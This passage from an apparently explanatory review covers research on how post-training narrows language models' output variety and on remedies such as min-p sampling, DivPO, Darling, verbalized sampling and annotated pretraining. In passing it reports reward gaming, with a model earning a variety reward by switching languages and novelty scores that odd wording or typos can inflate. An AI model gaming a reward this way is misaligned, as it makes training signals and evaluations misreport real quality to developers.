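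The evidence most favors the view that the data cause the loss of variety, at least in training on example answers. The comparison of single-source and multi-source data in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* fits the Think line's heavy loss of variety at SFT. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether the method matters when the data are deliberately one-sided. They trained models to choose one side in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions on which people with different values disagree, such as those who put the individual first and those who put the group first. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, even on topics left out of the training.

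With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. They usually failed because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view, and much less often because they refused. The loss was greater than in *NoveltyBench*, where leading models could still produce other answers on request. The experiment shows what one-sided training data can do, but real data are rarely so lopsided, so the result may not apply to commercial chatbots.

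Typicality bias, the other half of the data view, remains largely untested here. It predicts that variety falls during preference tuning, and Instruct did lose variety at that stage. But many of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 did not come from people. Some of Instruct's, for example, used judgements by a GPT model.

Rath and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of methods, which also bears on the error view. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and used 1,500 school mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO without a KL penalty. For the other, they had the model answer each problem eight times and fine-tuned the copy on the shortest correct answer. They repeated each run three times and then drew 32 answers to each of 100 new problems. The number of distinct final answers per problem fell by 1.3 with GRPO and rose by about 0.6 with supervised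 fine-tuning, the reverse of the pattern in the Think line. Because the example answers came from the model itself, they could not impose a narrower teacher's habits.

Much of that difference came from wrong answers. GRPO raised accuracy to 63%, while the fine-tuned copy's accuracy fell to 57%, slightly below the starting model's. A model that is wrong more often gives more distinct wrong answers. When Rath and colleagues compared only correct solutions, GRPO's still had 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences. Cutting all the solutions to the same length left a gap of 14%. Reinforcement learning therefore removed some variety from correct solutions too, though this measure counts only differences in wording and can't show whether the model lost any ways of solving a problem.

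## What pushing for novelty costs in coherence

Most post-training makes a model's answers more predictable. Users and developers who want more surprising answers can push the model the other way, usually by raising the temperature. This also introduces errors, which do more damage the longer the answer is.

### Small risks add up

A model draws words one at a time, and each draw has a small chance of producing a word that derails the text, such as one from another language or the name of a character who has already died. The model then continues from that word, so the rest of the answer often goes wrong too. If the risk is 0.5% per word, the chance that a 200-word answer contains no such word is 0.995 to the power 200, or about 37%. For a 1,000-word story, the chance is less than 1%. For 90% of 200-word answers to contain no such word, the risk would have to be about 0.05% per word.

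Raising the temperature increases this risk quickly because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that explains a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, and the six words in the paper's table share 99.9%. At a temperature of 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and the six words share about 54%. The combined probability of all the other words rises from about 0.1% to about 46%, although each one is still very unlikely.

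### Cutting off the tail

Samplers such as top-p and min-p are meant to prevent this by discarding unlikely words before each draw. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 90 or 95%. At high temperatures, that set becomes very large. In the rainbow sentence at a temperature of 3, top-p raises "light" only to 38.2%, and about 40% of the probability still goes to words outside the six.

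Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off for the rainbow sentence is 3.44%, and only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 81% and 19%. In a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", the most likely next word has a probability of only 11.9% at the same temperature, so the cut-off drops to about 1.2% and many words remain. Min-p therefore removes more words when the model is confident than when many continuations are plausible.

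The table shows the accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues reported for a model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, on school mathematics.

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p has its largest lead where every method does badly, and top-p at 0.7 has the best score in the table. On a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 26.3% at a temperature of 2, against 5.8% for plain sampling. But each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The gap shows that the model could still give a readable answer with min-p, but it is little evidence of whether the model could reason.

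### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and concluded that it improves neither quality nor variety. Participants in the original human study scored text from three samplers, but the published analysis left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests comparing min-p with the other two samplers on quality and variety at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

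Nguyen's team then ran a new study with complete stories and different raters. Min-p outscored the other samplers in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but it scored lower there than at less extreme settings, so anyone looking for the best stories would not have chosen those conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large sweep on school mathematics, covering 31 temperatures and allowing the same number of settings for each sampler. Min-p's best score was about the same as the others'.

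The two teams were partly asking different questions. Nguyen's team compared samplers at the same temperature, which suits a user who has already chosen a high temperature. Their critics compared each sampler's best results, which is the right comparison for finding the frontier between coherence and novelty.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. La Rosa tested 13 open models on 50 school mathematics problems and 50 harder exam questions, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on the exam questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six scored lower because more of their outputs ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

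Where a model stayed accurate, no sampler did noticeably better than plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but there were so few questions that the true gain could be as large as 9. Where a model's accuracy fell sharply at 1.3, every sampler helped, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Default temperatures are usually between 0.6 and 1.0, so min-p mostly fixes a problem that ordinary users don't encounter.

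La Rosa's results are also consistent with a small risk at each token adding up over longer answers. The median exam answer was 398 tokens long and the median mathematics answer 212, and only two models lost heavily on mathematics. If each token carried a 0.2% risk of going wrong, 65% of the shorter answers would stay intact but only 45% of the longer ones. The two tests differ in other ways, so length may not fully explain the difference in losses. Post-training also matters. Hermes 3, which shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19 points on the exam questions, while Llama lost 38.

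These tests measure correct answers, not good writing. For stories, *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports ratings by 14 doctoral students. With top-p, as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 2.0, the score labelled creativity fell from 7.6 to 3.6 out of 10 and the score labelled coherence rose from 4.8 to 7.6. With min-p, the first fell from 6.9 to 6.0 and the second rose from 5.3 to 6.6. The two labels are almost certainly swapped. If so, raising the temperature made the stories more creative and less coherent, and both changes were smaller with min-p. There were only three stories per setting, so this is weak evidence that min-p does better on fiction than on mathematics.

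### Good words far down the list

These samplers all rely on good words ranking above bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this by forcing a model to use a particular next word, letting it complete the answer with its most likely words, and having a language model grade the result.

In one test, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters had begun a very short story with "In". The likeliest next token, "2045", led to a story that scored 10 out of 10. The 507th likeliest led to a story that opened with "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and also scored 10. The 508th, a Chinese word, led to a story that scored 5. The 35,007th, "Darth", led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, which scored 10. A rule that keeps only the top 500 tokens therefore excludes some good openings, while one that keeps the top 35,000 includes many bad ones.

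This loss also compounds over an answer. If a cut-off strict enough to keep the text sound discards 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the reachable share shrinks exponentially with the number of steps where good and bad words are mixed. Their theorem covers every rule that cuts a ranked list of words at some point, however that point is set.

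Even a perfect ranking would leave a problem, because models put most of their probability on the top few words. Suppose each word in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one before, so the probabilities are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. If only the top two words are valid at each step, there are 1,024 valid ten-word answers.

| Temperature | Answers that are valid | Effective number of valid answers |
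|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |

At a temperature of 2, the model covers far more of the valid answers, but two out of three attempts fail. The paper's second theorem shows that, for distributions of this shape, if validity is held to any fixed standard, the share of valid answers covered shrinks exponentially as the number of choices grows.

To measure the cost in practice, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that keeps only words their grading method had marked as good, and used it for the first two words of each answer. They then tuned each ordinary sampler to give the most variety it could while keeping at least 80% of its answers valid. On an embedding measure of variety, the filter scored 0.40, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest words) 0.33, min-p 0.29, and top-p and plain sampling 0.25 each. These scores varied by 0.11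 to 0.15 either way, so the order of the samplers is uncertain. The grader agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time.

The filter can't be used in practice because it needs to know in advance which words are good. But it shows that a model has more good answers available than its probabilities alone can separate from bad ones, so a system with another way to check validity could achieve a better trade-off. Larger models ranked good words slightly better on average, but the share of good continuations they recovered under a strict cut-off did not rise steadily with size.

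### Originality against quality

Lowering the temperature makes a model copy more from its training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built a tool to search for passages of generated text in the 334 billion tokens used to train Pythia, a family of open base models. In human writing from after the data was collected, 98% of ten-token sequences were new, meaning they did not appear in the training data. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figure was 93% with plain sampling, 71% at a temperature of 0.5 and 69% at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token. Much of the copied text was software licences and standard code. Pythia is an old family, and the study measured novelty but not quality.

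In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine originality and quality into a single novelty score. Originality is the share of short token sequences in an answer that do not appear in the model's training data. GPT-4o rates quality from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5.

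OLMo models received 250 prompts for each of three tasks. The tasks were finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with odd household objects. Each cell gives quality and then originality, measured on five-token sequences.

| Model | Stories | Poetry | Practical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 billion parameters | 0.61, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.51 |
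| Base, 7 billion | 0.77, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.46, 0.52 |
| Tuned, 7 billion | 0.85, 0.42 | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.56 |
| Tuned, 7 billion, asked for novelty | 0.78, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.72 | 0.55, 0.52 |

The larger base model did better on either originality or quality in every task and about as well on the other, and the tuned model did better on both. Model size and post-training therefore moved the frontier between originality and quality outwards. Asking the tuned model for novelty on stories and poetry moved it along the frontier, raising originality a little and lowering quality. On practical problems, the same request lowered both scores. Raising the temperature of the 7-billion-parameter base model from 0.5 to 2.0 kept increasing originality, but quality fell faster beyond a point that differed between tasks.

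Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that methods applied when the model answers mostly trade quality for originality or the reverse. In one of their own experiments, though, both scores rose slightly on poetry and on practical problems when they showed the base model five examples chosen for novelty instead of random ones. The base model was evidently below its quality-originality frontier on those tasks.

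Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training raised originality, although it usually reduces variety. They drew one answer per prompt, so their measure can't detect a model that gives everyone the same original poem. The finding also rests on a single pair of base and tuned models. They note that Ximing Lu and colleagues, who compared outputs with a large body of web text instead of the model's own training data, found that preference tuning lowered originality.

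Like other counts of word sequences, the originality score counts a paraphrase as original, so a story about Elias and his lighthouse would score well if its wording were new. Only the quality rating can detect nonsense, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.53 to 0.62.

### Editing a model for originality

*CreativityNeuro* describes a way to change a model's weights without further training. The method runs short creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and others such as "Be precise", and for each set ranks the weights by their size and the strength of the signal they receive. It then enlarges the weights that rank high for the creative prompts but not for the others.

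The researchers applied this to six tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and chose the settings that scored highest on a test of naming ten unrelated nouns. The edited models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for models given creative prompts. Then 720 people rated the models' unusual uses for a brick, a paperclip or a fork, and their ideas for a game show challenge. The edit raised originality by 0.36 standard deviations for the unusual uses and by 0.40 for the challenges. Surprise, rated only for the unusual uses, rose by 0.43, but usefulness fell.

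This cost is to be expected, because usefulness correlated negatively with both originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64) in the unedited models' answers. One edited model generated the idea of hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, which raters found highly original but not very useful.

To test whether the edit did more than trade one for the other, the researchers measured how much of the three-dimensional space of originality, surprise and usefulness the best answers covered. The edited models covered 15.2% more, but the p-value was 0.18, so a gain this large would appear fairly often by chance even if the edit had no effect on coverage. The result is compatible with both a real improvement and a simple trade-off.

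The edit also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 3.1 points. When the researchers did not edit the weights that mattered most for that test, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that the same weights serve both original thinking and factual recall, though they acknowledge that their way of ranking weights could explain the further drop.

### Rewarding novelty in training

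A developer can train for novelty directly instead of editing weights. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected over 200,000 rated human responses to creativity tests and turned some of them into about 42,000 pairs in which raters had found one response more creative. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these pairs with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO counts every pair equally, but their version multiplies each pair's weight by a score for the preferred response, so pairs with higher-scoring winners influence training more. The score can combine variety, novelty, surprise and quality.

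The resulting models scored higher than GPT-4o and other assistants on variety, novelty and surprise, and kept fairly high quality. When the researchers also targeted the quality score, quality rose but the other targeted score fell, so a trade-off remained. The models were also more likely to give unsafe or toxic replies, even to harmless requests, possibly in part because some of the data came from tests of malevolent creativity.

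The automatic results are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers evaluated the models with the same formulas for variety, novelty and surprise that they had used in training. Two other checks avoid this problem. On *NoveltyBench*, the models gave more distinct answers than the assistants, though a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone gave higher-quality answers. In a blind comparison of sentences, raters found the version trained on variety, novelty and surprise more creative than every other model, including GPT-4o. But the test had only 320 comparisons, about 16 for each of 20 pairings of models, and raters judged only creativity, on a single task.

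### New ideas or odd wording

A model trained on a novelty score might learn to write strangely without having new ideas, and the formulas in *Creative Preference Optimization* allow this. They measure how far apart in meaning the words of a response are, then define novelty as the difference between that distance and the distance in other responses to the same prompt. Calling a brick "a doorstop for a velvet glacier" would probably score higher than calling it a doorstop, although the idea is the same. Only the size of the difference counts, so an unusually repetitive response also scores as novel. Surprise is the improbability of the text under another language model, so a typing error raises it as easily as a good metaphor does.

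The design limits the damage because the score only decides how much each pair counts, and the preferred response in every pair is one that a person wrote and raters found more creative. The model therefore gains nothing by producing gibberish. Rewarding the model's own outputs lacks this protection. In the mathematics experiment, for example, the model got its variety reward by switching languages.

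Steering, another method in the *CreativityNeuro* experiments, is the clearest case of a test score rising without a reliable gain in originality. It adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it writes. On the test of unrelated nouns, its average percentile was 93.9, against 94.1 for the weight edit. But when people judged the model's uses for a brick and game show challenges, the weight edit reliably increased originality and steering did not.

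Human ratings are a better check than any formula, but they may not be conclusive, since unusual wording can impress raters too. A more direct test would be to rewrite each answer in plain words without changing its idea, then have new raters compare the rewrites. If the trained model's answers still seemed more original, the training would have produced new ideas.

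## Whether variety can be restored without losing quality

Raising the temperature brings back bad answers along with good ones. A better remedy would restore only the good answers that post-training made rare. If the model can still produce them but does so less often, a different prompt may be enough. If post-training removed that ability, only further training can restore it.

Some evidence suggests that models can still produce varied outputs, even if they rarely do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) generated about 1.1 million poems and found that they were largely alike overall, but that the rare ones still varied widely. *CreativityNeuro* found similar evidence by editing model weights. When asked for unrelated nouns, each unedited model drew an average of 25.5% of its words from its ten most frequent ones. The edit cut that share by 10.2 percentage points and raised the entropy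 of the vocabulary by 0.59 nats, which makes the effective number of words about 1.8 times as large. The edit involved no further training, so the extra words came from what the models had already learned.

### Asking for answers with their probabilities

The best-known prompting remedy is verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask only for answers below a certain probability, and variety rises as that threshold falls.

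The argument for asking a model for several replies with their probabilities starts from a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its most probable reply. If asked for one coffee joke, it tells the same joke every time. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the model joked five times in a row that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. If asked for five jokes with probabilities, the same model still gives its most probable reply, but that reply is now a set that typically contains five different jokes.

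They also argue that asking for probabilities works better than asking for a plain list, because the most probable reply then approximates the spread of answers that the base model learned. This is less certain, since a stated probability is only more text the model writes. But it fits the title finding of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), because verbalized sampling only asks the model to describe a distribution.

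On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of a direct request, measured with embeddings. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, which also gained more variety. Having the model think first avoided the drop in quality. On questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", the method produced more of them, and almost every answer was still correct.

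A direct request for one answer is a weak baseline, because any request for five answers at once should produce more varied ones. Asking for a plain list of answers is a fairer comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
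| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list alone accounts for over 90% of the gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories, where nearly all of the gain comes from the request for probabilities.

Another of their experiments tested the outputs as training data, without relying on any measure of variety. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, had a third model solve them, and fine-tuned small models on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested in lists raised it to 34.3%, basic verbalized sampling to 36.1% and its best variant to 37.5%. The extra variety evidently helped the small models learn.

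### Is a plain list just as good?

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (April 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for a list, or worse. They measure diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. They tested four prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. Two simply asked for all possible answers, one with probabilities and one without. The other two used the more formal instructions of verbalized sampling, again with and without probabilities. The table gives the percentage coverage for 50 answers.

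| Prompt | Llama, simple questions | GPT-4o, simple questions | Llama, open requests | GPT-4o, open requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Plain list with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Formal instructions, no probabilities | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Formal instructions with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

The plain list beats the original form of verbalized sampling in all four columns, but the formal instructions seem to have lowered the scores, perhaps because they sit in a separate system message and require each answer to be in its own tags. The last two rows differ mainly in the request for probabilities, which either helped or made no difference there. Adding probabilities to the plain list clearly hurt only GPT-4o.

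Liu and colleagues asked for as many short answers as possible, such as days of the week or titles for a memoir. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for five poems or stories at a time, and their raters saw a benefit over lists for these. For short suggestions, a list is probably all a user needs.

Both groups found that asking for many answers in one reply gives more variety than asking for one answer many times. It can also lower quality. When Liu and colleagues took real chat requests, picked a model at random for each question and asked for one answer at a time, 50 answers included 13.7 distinct ones, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for lists doubled the number of distinct answers to 27.8 but lowered quality to 3.7. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were about a third as long, and later answers were worse. Coverage still rose from 9.9% to 18.1%, so lists help someone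 who reads every answer and keeps the best, but may not help someone who uses them all.

A user can also switch models or change how a model reasons. Liu and colleagues calculated that picking the best of 18 models for each question would raise coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. A program they trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3%. Xu and Zhang (2026) report in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* that pooling the answers a model gives after reasoning in several languages also increases variety.

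### Training on rare good answers

Several training methods change which answers the model learns to prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually trains a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant, DivPO, which draws a pool of answers from the model and scores each with a reward model. The developer sets a margin as a share of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that margin of the highest score count as good, and those within it of the lowest count as bad. DivPO then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common bad one.

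The four jokes in the earlier example have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and ratings of 8, 8, 6 and 2. A margin of 25% is 1.5 points, so the first two jokes count as good and the fourth as bad. DivPO prefers the second joke because the model produces it less often than the first. With a margin of 40%, or 2.4 points, the third joke also counts as good, and DivPO prefers it despite its rating of 6 because it is the rarest of the three good jokes. The margin sets how much quality the developer will give up for variety, much like the threshold in MARA.

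Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person's first name, birthplace and occupation 10,000 times. Before DivPO training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After it, the model's answers were up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO. On a task of choosing five keywords for a story, variety rose by 74.6%, and quality stayed close to that of the standard methods. The 45.6% gain is less impressive than it looks, because that version of DivPO chose training pairs by how rare their words were, and the test measured variety by counting different words.

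### Multiplying quality by variety

Darling, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewards a model for variety as well as quality. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier groups those with the same meaning. Each answer's variety score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies this score by the reward model's quality score, then reinforces answers whose product is above average.

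Suppose a model writes four jokes. Two are the same pun, rated 9, one is a different joke rated 8, and one is a dud rated 2. If the reward is quality alone, the average is 7, so each copy of the pun is 2 points above average and the different joke is only 1 above. Darling multiplies each joke's rating by the fraction of the other jokes that differ from that joke. Each copy of the pun differs from two of the other three, so its reward falls to 9 × 2/3 = 6, while the different joke keeps its 8 and the dud its 2. The average is now 5.5, so the different joke is 2.5 points above average, each copy of the pun is 0.5 above, and the dud is 3.5 below. Training still discourages the dud, but it now encourages the different joke most.

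The table compares models trained on 10,000 real chat prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred a model's answer to a standard one. The last column comes from *NoveltyBench*.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| With GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| With DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| With Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
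| Llama 3.3 70B before this training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| With GRPO, quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| With Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling beat GRPO on both quality and variety, so the GRPO models were below the frontier. However, part of Darling's gain in quality comes from dropping a GRPO step that rescales the rewards within each group of answers. Without that step, plain GRPO reaches a win rate of 52.6% on the smaller model, which reduces Darling's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6. The gain in variety remains, since plain GRPO without the step still gives only 2.28 distinct answers.

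The variety score also partly measures what Darling trains for, because Darling's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one *NoveltyBench* uses. The classifier can miss problems in the answers. In one published example, a user wants one shop for a leather wallet and asks the model not to explain. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon all four times. After training with Darling, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a few sentences of reasons. The paper treats the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, though they send the user to the same shop, and all four answers ignore the request not to explain.

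The results on competition mathematics avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

### Several example answers per prompt

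Supervised fine-tuning usually gives the model one example answer per prompt, even when the prompt has many good answers. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, study what happens when developers keep several. They split the random error in the training signal into a part that comes from which prompts the data include and a part that comes from which answers. With *N* prompts and *K* answers to each,

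variance = (variance between prompts) / *N* + (variance between answers) / (*N* × *K*).

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from the answers. The best number of answers per prompt, *K*, is √((answer variance / prompt variance) × (prompt cost / answer cost)). If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs as much as 16 answers, the best *K* is 4. On a fixed budget, four answers per prompt then give about a quarter less variance than one. Sixteen are no better than one, because the extra answers use up money that could have bought more prompts.

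Keeping a random selection of answers preserves the source model's mix, while keeping the highest-scoring ones narrows it to what the reward model scores highly, and drawing more candidates can narrow it further. In the fine-tuning experiments of Amin and colleagues, training on several answers per prompt consistently helped models match the true spread of answers, most of all when the answers varied a lot and few prompts were near-duplicates. But if the answers come from a model whose outputs have already narrowed, as many post-training examples do, keeping more of them restores little variety.

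### Choosing the content before writing

Springer, Advani and colleagues argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (May 2026) that fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer well and what to write about. Developers want the first, but the second comes from a limited set of examples and replaces the much wider range of subjects in the base model's training text. Their method separates the two.

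One method adds short tags before each passage in the base model's training data. A language model writes these tags, which give the passage's topic, location, characters and so on. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also get tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so the way it chooses tags changes little. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes some tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

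Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and had each write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled every story on eight attributes, including genre, location and narrative structure, and the variety score is the average entropy of those labels. The largest model scored 8.56 as a base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the annotation method, which closed about 85% of the gap. For the smaller models, the method closed about 73% and 56%. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary models', and the stories were more varied at the same judged quality.

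An experiment with about 200,000 short stories, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, tested whether training on a narrow range of examples narrows a model's output. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The number of topics had much less effect on models trained with annotations. This is some of the clearest evidence that narrow training data reduces variety and that the effect can be avoided.

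Using this method on existing models would be expensive. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, variety stayed close to the ordinary level, so a developer would have to train a new base model. The models were tiny by current standards and had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The tags also overlap with the scored attributes, and the stories are not always good. One published sample opens with soaring crime and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

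Two other methods also choose the kind of answer first. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in which special markers specify the kind of answer the model should write. *PRISM* (2026) lets the software select among several kinds of correct answer, and reports that this kept attempts varied while models trained on mathematics and code.

### New names for the same story

All these remedies raise some measure of variety, but stories can still be alike in ways the measure leaves out. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that even after training designed to preserve variety, stories still converged on similar emotional arcs (how the mood of a story rises and falls) and types of opening. The preliminary diagnosis is that the reward contains hidden preferences, which training exploits and so amplifies.

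This is an early result, but it is what one would expect from how the remedies work. Darling's classifier checks whether two answers have the same meaning, so ten stories with different plots can count as varied even if they all end in quiet acceptance. Adding emotional arcs to the score would fix that pattern but leave any others that nobody had thought to measure. The same problem arose in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, where whatever the designers left out of the score fell to its lowest value.

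Character names show the problem on a small scale. In the November 2026 study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, banning the usual names gave the models new favourites and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries, so the models were inventing more names.

One remedy tracks how often the model uses each character name instead of banning names. The model writes the story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program counts how often the model has used each name in an earlier sample and in the current run, and favours sets of little-used names. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, about what 250 equally common names would give. Using placeholders and sampling names this way cut repetition by 89% on its own, and adding the count brought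 the reduction to 95%. The names were about as likely to be real as before.

The count helps because ordinary prompts include no record of earlier outputs. Verbalized sampling gives one user five different answers, but the next user may get the same five. Only a system that tracks its output across requests can prevent that, and its designers have to decide what to track. This one tracked names, which the model chose after writing the story, so the story may still be about a lighthouse keeper even if his name is rarer than Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe creative variety beyond names as an open problem.

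### How far prompting can go

Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that mode collapse "can be mitigated at inference time", when the model answers, without any training. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 lay in the model's weights, and *PRISM* cites them for the point that the loss of variety does not come from decoding choices alone. The two claims rest on different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict.

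The evidence that prompting can restore variety comes from poems written by Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at each stage of its training. The base model's embedding variety was 45.4%. With a direct request, variety fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base level. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout, which after DPO was 67% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues drew single answers from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, so they didn't test whether asking for several answers would have helped.

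Springer and colleagues tested whether prompting could restore variety in tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They had the models brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or write several stories in one conversation with an instruction to vary them. The second method increased variety more, but the stories were still much less varied than the base models'. Verbalized sampling also restored only part of the lost variety, leaving a third of the base model's variety unrecovered.

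Restoring all of a base model's variety may not be a sensible goal, since some of that variety is error. A human group is a better standard, and leading models roughly matched a human group on *NoveltyBench* when they could see their earlier answers. Prompting may therefore be enough for a user who wants ten ideas from a capable model, but it does not help people who type a plain request and take the first reply.

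Prompting can also fail almost completely. Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of questions about values and prompted them for the other side by describing a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and telling them to answer by it, without giving example answers. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 hardly ever followed such instructions for both sides of a question. It kept this ability longer when it answered in its own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, though further training weakened that ability too.

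Even this loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the model further, using only questions that asked which answer expressed which view. Its success rate at taking either side on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept the default view it had learned. The model had probably retained the opposing values even though prompts could no longer elicit them, because so little training could hardly have taught them from scratch. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition questions and the steering instructions have similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

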